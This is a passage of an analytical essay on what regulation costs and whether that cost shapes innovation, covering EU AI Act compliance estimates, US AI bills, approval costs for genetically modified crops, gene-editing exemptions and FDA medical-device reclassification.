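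Two figures recur in the debate about the EU AI Act, a compliance cost of up to €400,000 and an increase in development costs of up to 17%. Both come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The study was finished in April 2021, more than three years before the Act became law, and estimated the cost of meeting five requirements from an earlier policy paper.

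The 17% figure comes from listing the tasks that each requirement would involve, estimating the hours from standard tables that the German statistical office uses, and checking the results with experts. Accuracy and robustness came to €10,733 per AI system, human oversight to €7,764, record-keeping to €4,390, information for users to €3,627 and training data to €2,763. The total is €29,277, or 17% of an assumed development cost of €170,000.

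This applies only to a high-risk system whose developer would otherwise do none of these things. After allowing for what companies already do and for learning over time, Renda and colleagues cut the estimate for 2025 by about 36%, to roughly €18,700, or 11%.

The percentage also depends on the assumed size of the project. If the compliance work stays much the same, it would add 73% to the cost of a system that takes €40,000 to develop, and 1.5% to one that takes €2 million. AI tools that reduce the development cost, F, therefore raise the percentage. But in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) expect software to take over much of the work of checking and correcting AI systems, which would also reduce the compliance cost, C.

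The €400,000 comes from a single worked example. Renda and colleagues interviewed Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees and no quality management system that launches one medical device. Setting up the system, paying outside auditors and documenting the product would cost between €193,000 and €330,050. Upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year, bringing the first-year total to €264,400–401,450. When the team presented the estimates at a workshop, six of the 11 respondents considered them the most realistic.

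Only €13,000–37,500 of that total is specific to the product. Nearly all the rest pays for company-wide quality and security systems, so if the company launched ten products, the upper estimate would be about €74,000 per product. A company that already has a quality system would pay €117,750–174,800 up front. A company with 50 employees and no such system would pay €216,000–319,000 in the first year, so halving the workforce cuts the bill by only about a fifth.

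Cobbaert's figures came from his experience with the EU's medical device law, and Renda and colleagues used them as a stand-in for an AI law that didn't yet exist. The developer of the X-ray tool needs a quality system under device law anyway, so the AI Act would add only part of its bill. A developer of hiring software may have no such system, but the Act lets most developers of listed uses assess their own products. That would save the outside assessors' fees, which make up as much as €114,150 of the €401,450. Renda and colleagues also estimated that a one-off examination of a single product would cost €16,800–23,000. This would suit a small developer much better, but industry experts told them it wasn't viable for software.

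### How the European figures grew

In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that one high-risk product would cost a small business up to €400,000, and that the European economy would face costs of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had probably reached the €30 billion figure by applying 17% to all investment in AI, although the original study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. The €400,000 was probably the sum of €330,000 for setting up a quality system and €71,400 for maintaining it for a year.

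Ben Mueller, who wrote the centre's study, said his figure accounted for the cost of a quality system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it misleading to count this cost, because most companies making AI already have such a system. Both approaches are reasonable, since an established supplier probably has a quality system but a start-up selling its first product may not.

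The centre also predicted that the Act would reduce a company's profit by 40%, according to Portfolio Adviser. A bill of €400,000 would do so only if the company's annual profit is €1 million, and about four-fifths of the bill is a one-time cost.

Later authors have repeated the maximums without the conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives both figures, and its source for the 17% is the article in which CEPS explained why that figure would not fully apply to most high-risk systems. Marino and Lane cite the same article but describe the 17% as a share of a system's "total expense", which is a larger base than its development cost.

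The most prominent estimate from 2026 also relies partly on the 2021 study. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, writes in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a company with 50 workers could face initial costs of €320,000–600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. Her lower figure is the top of the 2021 range for a company of that size and already includes the first year's upkeep. Her upper figure also includes recurring costs. It equals the sum of three items that she attributes to a 2025 study by the German AI Association: €300,000 in annual operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

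When the European Commission proposed amending the Act in 2025, it considered the changes too technical to need a full impact assessment. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) mostly adjusts the earlier cost estimates rather than measuring costs again. It estimates that simpler paperwork would save a small mid-cap (a company just above the EU's limit for small and medium-sized firms) €2,000 per high-risk system, a quarter of the €8,000 that the 2021 study gave for records and user information.

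The Commission asked companies that had signed its voluntary AI Pact how missing technical standards would affect their costs. It concluded that costs would rise by an average of 34% without standards. But 40% of respondents gave no figure, and the average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase. Those who gave a figure expected an average increase of about 57%, using the midpoint of each range they chose and 80% for the top range. On a base cost of €29,277, the error understates the increase by almost €7,000 per system.

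The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save €297–433 million a year. More than half of the estimated saving came from relaxing a duty to ensure that staff understand AI. That duty applies to companies using any kind of AI and has little to do with high-risk products.

### Large models and American rules

Compliance appears to cost much less, relative to development, for general-purpose models than for applications. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, estimated compliance at 0.07–1.34% of the capital cost of building a model, compared with the 17% estimated for an application. The estimate for models assumes that five people on San Francisco salaries spend three months on each model and that the model fails its first external evaluation. It is based on a draft by the European Parliament, and the final duties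 differ.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with New York's bill on frontier developers. The estimates were 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year and 280–1,600 hours in each later year. They were based on the June 2025 version of the bill, which included regular third-party audits that the final law doesn't require. At $100 an hour, the first year would cost $107,000–281,000, which is less than 0.06% of revenue even for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. Language models' estimates are weak evidence, but if these were ten times too low, the cost would still be under 0.6% of revenue.

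California's official estimates cover rules that apply to many more businesses. Under its privacy law, a company whose use of personal data poses a significant risk must assess that risk, which would take an estimated 120 hours and cost $6,768 in the first year. Giving people notice of automated decisions and a chance to opt out would add 240–360 hours and $21,874–32,810. Rinehart (2025) points out in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that a small business may have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost of the risk assessment to $17,760.

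Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also asked language models to estimate the cost of complying with these rules. Their estimates were generally higher than the official ones, which he takes as a sign that officials underestimate. But the models' estimates vary too much to settle the matter. For a proposed federal reporting rule, Claude's estimate of 1,140 hours was about four times ChatGPT's. Rinehart (2025) used the same method in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* to estimate that a broader bill on automated decisions would cost each company $2–6 million over ten years.

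Official figures can be badly wrong in either direction. The government estimated that the federal reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total, across at most 15 companies. That is 333 hours each if all 15 have to report, but 1,000 if only five do. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found one paperwork estimate that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

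### Voluntary spending, missing products and sponsors

Even a carefully defined regulatory cost may include work that a company would have done without the rule. A bank has reason to test its credit software because errors lose it money, and a device maker has reason to run a trial because hospitals may refuse to buy without one. Of the main estimates, only the 2021 AI study deducts such spending, which it puts at 36% of the total. If the same share applied elsewhere, the industry figure would fall from $35.1 million to about $22 million for crops, and the figure for 510(k) devices would fall from $24 million to about $15 million. The right deduction is probably smaller for products with low returns, because their developers can afford less voluntary testing. The same rule would then add more to their costs than to those of a lucrative product.

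The surveys also exclude products that never reached the market. Phillips McDougall counted only traits approved in at least seven countries, so its average leaves out money companies spent on traits that failed. But companies seek approval in seven countries only when they expect large sales, and a developer with a smaller product might choose fewer markets or submit less evidence. The average can therefore be too low as an estimate of what companies spend per success, including failures, and too high as an estimate for a smaller product.

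Products that developers drop as soon as they learn the price are a bigger problem, because diversion concerns these products. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might stay out of high-risk AI to avoid the extra costs. This would reduce the total compliance bill, as the study notes, so a rule that drove every small developer out of a field could look cheap.

Most of the sponsors had an interest in the result. The crop and device industries supported the surveys of their own members, and companies that know a survey will feature in a campaign for lighter rules have a reason to report high costs. The Commission paid for the cost estimate of its own proposal. A sponsor can influence a figure without falsifying anything, by choosing which spending counts as regulatory. The parts of an estimate, such as the hours for a particular test, are therefore more useful than the total.

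### Sales needed to recover the cost

The table below converts these estimates into the sales needed to cover them. It assumes that 20% of revenue is left for compliance after running and development costs, so a product needs sales of five times C. At a margin of 50%, which some software may reach, it would need twice C. The figures ignore interest and the chance of rejection, both of which raise the sales needed.

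Suppose the X-ray tool sells for €5,000 a year per clinic, and its developer has to pay the highest European estimate, regardless of which law imposes the cost. Set-up and five years of upkeep would cost €687,050, and the developer would need about 137 clinics for the full five years to recover it. For crops, Phillips and Williams assume a company earns $10 a year per hectare planted with its trait. At that rate, the company would be unlikely to recover even the lowest likely approval cost, about $500,000, within ten years in at least 40 maize-growing countries.

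| Product or company | Estimated regulatory cost | Sales needed at a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Crop trait, seven markets (2011 industry survey) | $35.1 million | $176 million |
| Crop trait, one market (average of 49 estimates) | $7.8 million | $39 million |
| Crop trait, one market (the 13 estimates from outside the 2007 study) | $0.9 million | $4.5 million |
| Blight-resistant potato, one country (whole project, including development) | $1.3–1.5 million | $6.5–7.5 million, if it were sold |
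| Medical device, 510(k) route | $24 million | $120 million |
| Medical device, premarket approval | $75 million | $375 million |
| High-risk AI system, developer with no existing practices | €29,277 | €146,000 |
| High-risk AI system, after deducting usual practice | €18,700 | €94,000 |
| First high-risk AI product of a 100-person company with no quality system, first year | €264,400–401,450 | €1.3–2.0 million |
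| Documentation and review of each further product at that company | €13,000–37,500 | €65,000–188,000 |
| Business under California's risk-assessment and automated-decision rules, first year | $28,600–39,600 | $143,000–198,000 |
| Frontier developer under New York's June 2025 bill, first year | $107,000–281,000 | $0.5–1.4 million |

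## Crop biotechnology: which crops reached farmers

If each new trait needs many millions of dollars in sales to pay for its approval, we would expect seed companies to modify widely grown crops such as maize rather than smaller ones such as lettuce. This is broadly what happened. Farmers grew 190 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2019, and maize, soybean, cotton and canola made up more than 98% of that area, according to *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* (Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, 2025). But maize and lettuce differ in many ways besides how easily their sales can cover a fixed cost, so the pattern alone doesn't show how much regulation contributed to it.

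### Counting the specialty crops

Jamie Miller and Kent Bradford of the University of California, Davis, published the best-known count in 2010. They studied specialty crops, meaning fruit, vegetables, nuts, turf and ornamental plants. In 2007 these crops brought in about 40% of the $140 billion in total farm receipts from 4% of the cropped land. Bodnar (2010), in *The regulatory bottleneck for biotech specialty crops*, quotes the explanations they set out to test: scientists might have stopped working on these crops or found few useful traits, projects might have failed during regulatory review, or developers might have given up because they expected buyers to refuse the products.

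Miller and Bradford compared research and field trials with the products on sale to find where projects stopped. According to ISAAA's *Biotechnology in Fruits and Vegetables* (2010), they covered scientific journals and field trials in 24 countries between June 2003 and October 2009, and found 313 publications on modified fruit and vegetables and 205 pieces of research on individual traits. *Whither "Orphan" GM Specialty and Small Market Crops?* (McHughen, 2011) reports from their data that almost 1,000 modified lines of these crops had entered American field trials. Yet only four kinds of product were on the market: virus-resistant papaya and squash, insect-resistant sweetcorn and violet carnations. All had won their first approval more than ten years earlier.

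Miller and Bradford concluded that the cost of approval was the main barrier, because sales of specialty seed, unlike sales of commodity seed, can't repay it. Their count rules out a lack of research, but it is weaker evidence on why the research didn't reach farmers. Breeders normally put the same gene into many lines and keep one or two, so 1,000 lines may amount to far fewer potential products. Most candidates in commodity crops fail too. McHughen, a critic of the rules who developed one of the few publicly developed crops to win approval, accepts that some specialty lines failed in trials or for business reasons.

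The count could also understate the loss. Most scientists at public institutions don't even consider developing a modified crop for commercial use, according to *Biotechnology and North American specialty crops* (2013), and an idea dropped that early doesn't appear in field-trial records. In an interview summarised in ISAAA's *Regulatory Process a Hindrance in Public Sector Development of GE Crops* (2010), Roger Beachy, who then ran the US Department of Agriculture's research funding agency, said the expense of regulation essentially kept public institutions from selling modified crops. He added that they lacked the expertise and facilities to prepare the regulatory documents.

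### Who holds the approvals

By 2022 the US Department of Agriculture had granted 136 petitions for nonregulated status. Hoffman (2022), writing from inside the department in *USDA's revised biotechnology regulation's contribution to increasing agricultural sustainability*, reports that seven crops account for 109 of them and that 80 cover plants whose only new traits are resistance to herbicides or insects. In Canada, multinational companies developed 131 of the 147 plants on the government's list (89%), smaller companies developed 15, and public breeders developed one. Multinationals also hold 90% of Argentina's approvals. One company has 40% of that country's modified crops, according to Whelan, Gutti and Lema (2020) in *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics*.

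A high fixed cost would produce this pattern because it favours large companies. Mergers would produce it too, and Whelan and colleagues counted each company under its present owner, after three decades of takeovers. Canada's list covers any plant with a new trait that could affect safety, whether it was genetically engineered or conventionally bred.

Specialty crops occupy so little land that their share of hectares would be small even if every one of them were modified, so the 2% figure is less informative than it sounds. It is harder to explain why farmers grow almost no modified wheat or rice, since those crops cover hundreds of millions of hectares and should easily repay a fixed cost.

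### A papaya that got through and a rice that stalled

In 1992, papaya ringspot virus, which stunts the tree and spoils the fruit, reached the district that grew most of Hawaii's papayas. A public research team led by the plant pathologist Dennis Gonsalves had been working since the 1980s on a papaya that resisted the virus because it carried one of the virus's genes. The Department of Agriculture cleared the papaya in 1996, the FDA finished its consultation in 1997, and growers had seed in 1998. Within about a decade, modified trees produced 90% of Hawaii's papayas.

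Several things helped Hawaii's virus-resistant papaya reach farmers. Its developers were publicly funded and didn't need a private return. Growers had no other resistant variety and faced ruin without one. The papaya also went through approval early, and Miller and Bradford found that the procedures had since become more demanding. Shoppers in Hawaii bought the fruit, so consumers don't refuse every modified food.

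Other crops failed commercially after their developers had paid for approval. The Department of Agriculture's own scientists developed a plum that resists a different virus and took it through American review. No one had commercialised it by 2018, according to CAST's *Regulatory Barriers to the Development of Innovative Agricultural Biotechnology* (2018), a report by a task force of agricultural scientists that included McHughen and Bradford. Plum pox had caused only limited outbreaks in the United States, so growers had little need of a resistant tree. The first modified food crop, a tomato, went on sale in 1994 and had disappeared by 2010. In the European Union, the chemical company BASF waited 13 years for approval of a modified potato and withdrew it after two years of limited production.

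The rice that stalled is unusual in having a nearly identical conventional counterpart. Scientists transferred Xa21, a gene that protects against bacterial blight, from a wild relative into cultivated rice by two methods, ordinary crossing and genetic engineering. According to CAST, the resulting plants have the same observable traits. The engineered rice also contained a short piece of plant-virus DNA that switches the gene on, and this DNA brought the rice under the Department of Agriculture's rules. Its developers shelved it because it would have needed extensive and expensive approvals. Breeders could use the conventional version without any review, and farmers in India and Bangladesh now grow it.

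The two versions of the rice carry the same gene but fall under different rules, so this is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in Miller and Bradford's count. Society also lost very little in this case, because farmers got the resistance anyway. With a free substitute available, the engineered rice could hardly have earned back even a small extra cost.

Golden Rice produces a precursor of vitamin A in the grain. Its co-inventor Potrykus (2010), in *Regulation must be revolutionized*, blamed regulation for delaying it by more than ten years and thought that similar public crops could reach people in five years rather than 15. He had an obvious interest in blaming regulation. Part of the delay was technical, because the first version contained too little of the nutrient and some later lines yielded less than ordinary rice. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021,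 but a court revoked the approval in 2024.

The director of HarvestPlus, an alliance of public and charitable bodies that develops more nutritious staple crops, said it had no plan to distribute modified crops "because of the high and difficult-to-predict costs of meeting regulatory requirements" and because many countries had no approval system. The quotation appears in *Agricultural Biotechnology* (Conko and Miller, 2005), an essay calling for lighter rules. HarvestPlus had no seed revenue to protect, so this is fairly good evidence that regulatory costs diverted its work. The rules probably limited what it could achieve, but it kept the same aim and continued to breed nutritious crops by conventional means.

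### Wheat and the rival explanations

In May 2004 Monsanto dropped its plans to sell a wheat that tolerated the herbicide glyphosate, citing changed market conditions. The cost explanation fits this case poorly, because wheat covers more land than almost any other crop and Monsanto had as much experience with approvals as any company in the world. Conko and Henry Miller (a different Miller from the one who counted specialty crops) attribute the decision to farmers who were reluctant to plant the wheat and food processors who were reluctant to use it, and they blame that reluctance on the rules in important export markets.

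The link to export rules is plausible. Grain handlers mix the harvests of many farms, so one unapproved variety can put a whole country's exports at risk. CAST notes that the European Union tolerates no trace of a modified crop it hasn't authorised. Canada deregistered McHughen's modified flax in 2001 because growers feared losing their European customers. When Argentina approved a drought-tolerant modified wheat in 2020, it held back sales until Brazil, its main customer, agreed to import the grain.

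Food companies might have refused Monsanto's wheat even if it had every approval. Most modified maize and soybean goes into animal feed, oil and fuel, whereas wheat goes into bread, where worried shoppers are more likely to notice it. Buyers refused the wheat in 2004 before their own governments had approved it, so their refusal doesn't show whether the missing approvals or shoppers' likely reactions were the reason.

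On either explanation, a low private return stopped the wheat. Lost export sales reduce R, and they hurt a large crop at least as much as a small one. A subsidy for testing would not have helped. It is also unclear whether society lost from the withdrawal, since farmers who never planted the new wheat would have shared any export losses, and Monsanto's accounts would have left out that harm.

The timing of the wider decline also suggests that foreign markets mattered. Gregory Graff and two colleagues traced 558 innovations in product quality, such as better nutrition or slower ripening. Work on such innovations levelled off around 1998 and then declined, according to *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, a UC Davis press release about their 2009 study. The researchers link the drop most closely to Europe's halt to approvals in 1998 and its influence on regulators elsewhere.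 The Council for Biotechnology Information paid for part of the study. In the United States, field trials of modified horticultural crops fell from about 120 in 1999 to about 20 in 2003, by Conko and Miller's figures. An approval cost that developers had faced since the 1980s would not cause such a sudden fall unless it had risen sharply. Europe's halt was also regulation, but developers couldn't get past it by spending more, as they could with a fixed cost.

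Politics determined where farmers could grow an insect-resistant aubergine from the Indian company Mahyco. India imposed a moratorium after scientists, farmers and campaigners objected, while Bangladesh approved four varieties in 2013–2014, according to *Biofortified Crops Generated by Breeding, Agronomy, and Transgenic Approaches*. Bangladeshi farmers have since had higher yields and used less insecticide, so India's moratorium probably left its own farmers worse off.

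Patents are a further obstacle. *Barriers and paths to market for genetically engineered crops* (Rommens, 2010) lists seven barriers, including the need for permission to use other people's inventions. The papaya team used patented methods, so Hawaii's growers had to obtain licences before anyone could distribute the seed. This was manageable for one crop on a few islands, where the patent owners had little to gain by refusing.

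Small seed markets would have limited these crops under any rules. Even with no regulatory spending, the average trait in the 2011 industry survey would have cost about $101 million, far too much for a crop like lettuce to repay. The argument is weaker for public projects, which can develop a crop for a small fraction of what companies spend. Approval can be their largest single expense, so a lighter rule might allow more of their crops to reach farmers.

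Developers worked on many specialty crops but sold very few, and some named the cost of approval as a reason. This record can't show how many crops the rule kept off the market, because it has no comparison group that faced the same markets, patents and shoppers without the rule. Gene editing has since provided closer comparisons.

### Argentina's exemption for gene-edited products

Gene editing changes a plant's or animal's DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving any foreign DNA behind. In 2015 Argentina became the first country to set up a procedure to decide, case by case, whether a gene-edited product counts as genetically modified. If the product contains no new combination of genetic material, which in practice means no stably inserted gene or construct, the government treats it like a conventional variety. Developers can ask for a decision before they start laboratory work. Lewi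 and Vicién (2020), in *Argentina's Local Crop Biotechnology Developments*, say developers got an answer within 60 days, which encouraged companies and public institutions to begin new projects.

Whelan and colleagues compared the exempt products with all the modified organisms that Argentina had approved since 1996. The table shows who developed each group, using percentages that Lubieniechi and colleagues took from that study. It also includes Canada's approvals for comparison.

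| Developer | Canada, plants with novel traits | Argentina, modified organisms | Argentina, exempt products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational companies | 89% | 90% | 9% |
| Small and medium-sized foreign companies | 5% | 2% | 32% |
| Public institutions and small and medium-sized domestic companies | 6% | 8% | 59% |

More developers had obtained exemptions in about three years than had won approval for modified organisms in 23 years. Most developers with exemptions had one or two products each, although a single public institute accounted for 23% of the applications. The products were also more varied, and more than a quarter were farm animals or fish, none of which Argentina had approved under the older rules. The traits included heat tolerance and fungus resistance, but herbicide tolerance was still common.

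Goberna, Whelan and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Editing*, later reported on all 35 consultations from 2015 to 2021. Local developers made 66% of them, whereas 95% of Argentina's modified organisms came from abroad. About 20 consultations concerned crops, ten concerned animals and five concerned microbes. But 60% of all the consultations were about hypothetical products.

That last figure undermines the comparison, because an inquiry about a planned product takes little effort, while an approved crop has been through years of trials and paperwork. Early ideas for modified crops were also varied, as Miller and Bradford's field trials show, but that variety later disappeared. A fairer test would compare the two at the same stage, either inquiries or products on sale.

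The technology changed along with the rule. Gene editing is cheaper and easier than older methods, so F fell when C did, and a small institute might have adopted it even without an exemption. Some traits are also possible with only one of the two technologies. Insect resistance normally requires a gene from a bacterium, which is why Whelan and colleagues found no insect-resistant plants among the exempt products. Several of these researchers also work for the Argentine agency that runs the system. Whelan and colleagues rightly call their evidence preliminary.

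### Comparisons that hold the technology constant

The FDA regulates gene-edited animals under the law on veterinary drugs, though it can let low-risk ones go on sale without full approval. Argentina and Brazil treat many of them as conventional. Lubieniechi and colleagues list four favourable decisions in Argentina, five in Brazil and one in the United States. AquaBounty's faster-growing tilapia and Acceligen's higher-yielding cattle, both from American companies, appear on the South American lists but not the American one. Heat-tolerant beef cattle passed in Argentina in 2020, in Brazil in 2021 and in the United States in 2022. Because the developers and the animals are the same, the rules are a more likely cause of the difference between countries here than in the Argentine study. But companies may also have chosen Argentina and Brazil for their climate and large herds, and ten decisions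 is a small sample.

From 2010, the US Department of Agriculture let developers ask by letter whether it regulated their plant. The answer depended largely on whether they had used DNA from a plant pest. Over the next decade, nearly four times as many organisations used this route as filed petitions, and they asked about more than five times as many crops. Hoffman concludes that the older rules were a significant barrier to any crop that fell under them. This is stronger evidence than the Argentine study because the two groups worked in the same country at the same time, although it still compares cheap letters with expensive petitions.

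Europe tightened its rules instead. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops were subject to the law on genetically modified organisms. According to *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026), by the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for deregulation, more than a third of the companies working on these techniques then cut back or stopped that research, and the largest moved their projects to countries with lighter rules. This is evidence of research moving between countries, but it doesn't show whether the remaining projects favoured large crops.

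Few gene-edited products have reached buyers anywhere. *Beyond the Edit* (2026), a review of gene editing in cereals, finds only a limited number on sale in the United States, Canada and Japan, all of which allow them, and none in the European Union by mid-2026. Its most complete example is a maize with altered starch from Corteva, one of the largest seed companies, the kind of product that did well under the old rules. A small developer, the Kyoto University start-up Regional Fish, has succeeded in Japan, where it sells three kinds of gene-edited fish. New varieties take years to breed, so more may follow. So far, the effect of exemptions is much clearer in who asks regulators about products than in what farmers grow.

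### New rules in the United States and Europe

The wider American exemptions of 2020 covered certain DNA changes that conventional breeding could also produce. Hoffman applied the new rules to 143 promising crop modifications from the scientific literature and judged that 63 might qualify for an exemption and 80 would need a review. Many of those reviews would not have required field data. In December 2024, a court ruling replaced the new rules with the older procedure before most new crops could have reached the market. By the Breakthrough Institute's count, large companies filed about 77% of petitions for modified crops in 2015–2020 and 2025. In 2026 the Department of Agriculture asked for public comment on replacing the whole system.

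The European Union adopted a law on gene-edited plants in 2026 that will apply from mid-2028. Plants with small changes that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding will be exempt from the full risk assessment for modified organisms. Plants with more complex changes will still need authorisation, and member states may ban their cultivation. Any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or kill insects will also need authorisation, however small the change.

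That exception will allow a clearer test than Argentina's reform did. From 2028, two edited plants of the same species could face very different costs in Europe depending only on the trait. If those costs steer development, companies breeding for European farmers should shift from herbicide tolerance towards traits such as disease resistance and nutrition, and should do so more than companies breeding for countries that exempt both kinds of plant.

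## Medical devices: what happened when approval became easier

Medical devices offer a cleaner comparison than gene editing, where the technology changed along with the rules. When the FDA reclassifies one type of device and leaves similar types in their old class, the fixed cost of approval drops on a known date while the device itself stays the same.

In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers collected all such reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and linked them to FDA applications, 1.2 million device patents, 9.7 million reports of device problems and a large database of insurance claims.

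### Comparing reclassified devices with others

Suppose companies file eight patents a year on a type of device, the FDA reclassifies it, and filings rise to 24. Some of that rise might have happened anyway. If filings on a comparable type that stayed in its old class rose from eight to 12 over the same years, the best estimate of the effect is 12, the rise of 16 minus the rise of four. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A rule change that affects some products but not others is a natural experiment, and the estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

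That assumption would fail if the FDA picked device types that were about to grow quickly. Rogers therefore left out moves from Class III to Class II that manufacturers had petitioned for. Patent filings rose more than twice as much after those moves as after the others. The FDA moved the remaining 12 types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, on its own initiative. Companies could hardly have predicted the timing. The decision on contact lenses took almost ten years, largely because the evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications. Most moves from Class II to Class I came in batches after Congress changed the law, and the FDA chose types with few reported injuries, using a cut-off it had not disclosed.

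Rogers compared the reclassified device types with three groups. For his preferred group, he matched each reclassified type with two types that the FDA never reclassified and that had similar numbers of patents and applications in the five years before the change. The second group was devices that treat similar conditions, and the third was devices that the FDA reclassified later. The reclassified types and their matches followed similar trends in the decade before the change.

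The table gives yearly averages per device type before the change, and the estimated effect against each comparison group.

| Outcome | Before | Matched types | Types treating similar conditions | Types reclassified later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class III to II** | | | | |
| Patent filings | 8.25 | +11.62 | +24.93 | +23.46 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | +3.20 | +3.05 |
| Companies submitting their first device | 0.07 | +0.42 | +0.45 | +0.44 |
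| Other companies new to the device type | 0.28 | +1.38 | +1.36 | +1.25 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | +3.07 | +2.86 |
| **Class II to I** | | | | |
| Patent filings | 16.46 | +10.35 | +32.26 | +34.82 |
| Companies newly patenting | 7.45 | +5.38 | +11.68 | +12.71 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77 | −1.12 | −3.39 |

### From Class III to Class II

Compared with the matched types, patent filings rose by about 140% and submissions of new devices by about 315%. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600%, but from a very low base. Across all 12 types, the FDA had received less than one such submission a year, and afterwards it received about six.

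Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, while patents climbed gradually. The jump probably includes devices that companies had already developed but had not thought worth putting through full approval, and some that were already on sale in Europe. A fixed cost would be expected to hold back such products. The slower rise in patents suggests that companies also began new research. Other inventors cited the later patents two to three times as often as would otherwise have been expected, and the stock market valued them about twice as highly. One contact-lens patent that followed the change was worth an estimated $930 million.

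Rogers found no sign that this work reduced work on similar device types, which would have meant that lighter rules merely drew engineers from one device to another. Many device inventors are doctors in narrow specialties who are unlikely to switch from lenses to spinal implants. But investors can switch, and the comparison would not show money leaving an unrelated field.

The least experienced companies responded most. Rogers measured experience by the total time a company had spent waiting for FDA decisions. Submissions rose by about 850% in the least experienced quarter of companies and by about 50% in the most experienced. The first figure is partly due to a lower base, since young companies had submitted little before, but the pattern is consistent with compliance costs falling most heavily on companies new to the process. Patenting also rose most among the companies with the fewest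 assets. To check whether large manufacturers were simply setting up subsidiaries, Rogers looked at 20 new makers of spinal implants that applied after a 2008 reclassification and found that only one was a subsidiary.

All the devices in the study belonged to established types, so the results apply to improvements in existing technology, not to the first device of its kind. They also don't show how much patients gained. A patent on a lens coating counts as much as a patent on the only implant for a rare heart defect, and Rogers did not sort the devices by how many patients needed them. He estimates that each reclassification brings benefits of $53 million a year, but that figure relies on standard values for patents, so it doesn't settle the benefit to patients. The subjects of the patents are slightly more informative, since growth was especially strong in catheter delivery systems and in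 coatings and polymers, which is consistent with less invasive treatment and implants that the body tolerates better.

### From Class II to Class I

Removing the lighter review had a smaller effect. Patent filings rose by about 63% against the matched types, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number of companies newly patenting rose by 72%, which is a firmer result. This is a different measure from the 600% above because makers of Class I devices generally don't submit them to the FDA, so Rogers could count only companies that patented something, whether or not they sold it.

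Prices probably fell after these changes, but by an uncertain amount. Rogers reports a 32% drop in the price of outpatient procedures that use the devices, but his estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 27%. It covers only 15 device types, which a language model linked to procedures in the insurance claims. When professional medical coders made the links, they connected 48 types and the fall was about 13%. The claims also cover only two years before the changes. For moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no clear change in prices, though he could link only three device types.

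Patent counts don't measure the benefit of cheaper procedures. The lower prices also suggest that some new entrants sold close substitutes for existing products. If so, the rise in entry overstates how much variety patients gained.

### Injuries and lawsuits

After devices moved from Class II to Class I, serious injuries were lower than expected from the comparison groups. Rogers estimates 61–71% fewer hospitalisations and, less certainly, 40–70% fewer deaths. These reductions are relative to the expected level, not the level before the move. The devices had averaged only 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, so the number could not have fallen by the estimated 1.77. Reports must have risen steeply for the comparison devices and much less for those that no longer needed review.

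Rogers uses liability to explain why devices would become safer when a regulator stops checking them. A manufacturer that had met the FDA's requirements could often use this as a defence when an injured patient sued. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, and in the 1990s many Class II devices had substantial protection too. Class I devices have none. A company whose device moved from Class II to Class I therefore avoided the review but became easier to sue, which gave it a reason to spend more on safety. A company whose device moved from Class III to Class II kept the defence.

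If liability explains the safety improvement, the effect should be strongest in companies with something to lose. A company with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying, so the threat of a large award matters less to it. Rogers found that the chance of patenting a safety feature rose by more than 150% among the largest companies and by less among smaller ones, whose injury record also improved less. Devices in another round of reclassification, in 2015, had no legal protection to lose, and their safety did not change. This is good evidence that liability explains the earlier improvement, because more competition or research should have improved safety in 2015 as well.

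Relying on lawsuits also has a weakness. The companies that gained most from lighter approval were small and inexperienced, and lawsuits deter such companies least because they have the least to lose. Even the smallest companies in this part of the analysis were listed on a stock exchange, so many start-ups would have even less to lose. Rogers suggests requiring companies below a certain size to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their safety.

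The safety record after devices moved from Class III to Class II is more worrying than Rogers's summary, which says that severe events did not increase. All three comparisons show about three more hospitalisations a year for each device type, from a starting level of 0.25, although only the preferred one is statistically significant. Some increase would be expected if doctors used the devices more, but Rogers could not adjust for use because too few device types matched a procedure in the claims. In his *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, described the injury results in an earlier draft as mixed and somewhat noisy. The data are compatible with either no change or a real increase in the risk to each patient.

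### The age of the device

Rogers also asked whether safety depended on how long a type of device had existed. When a technology is new, no one knows all the ways it can fail, and a trial may reveal some of them. Decades later, engineers have written technical standards that cover the known failures, so another trial reveals less.

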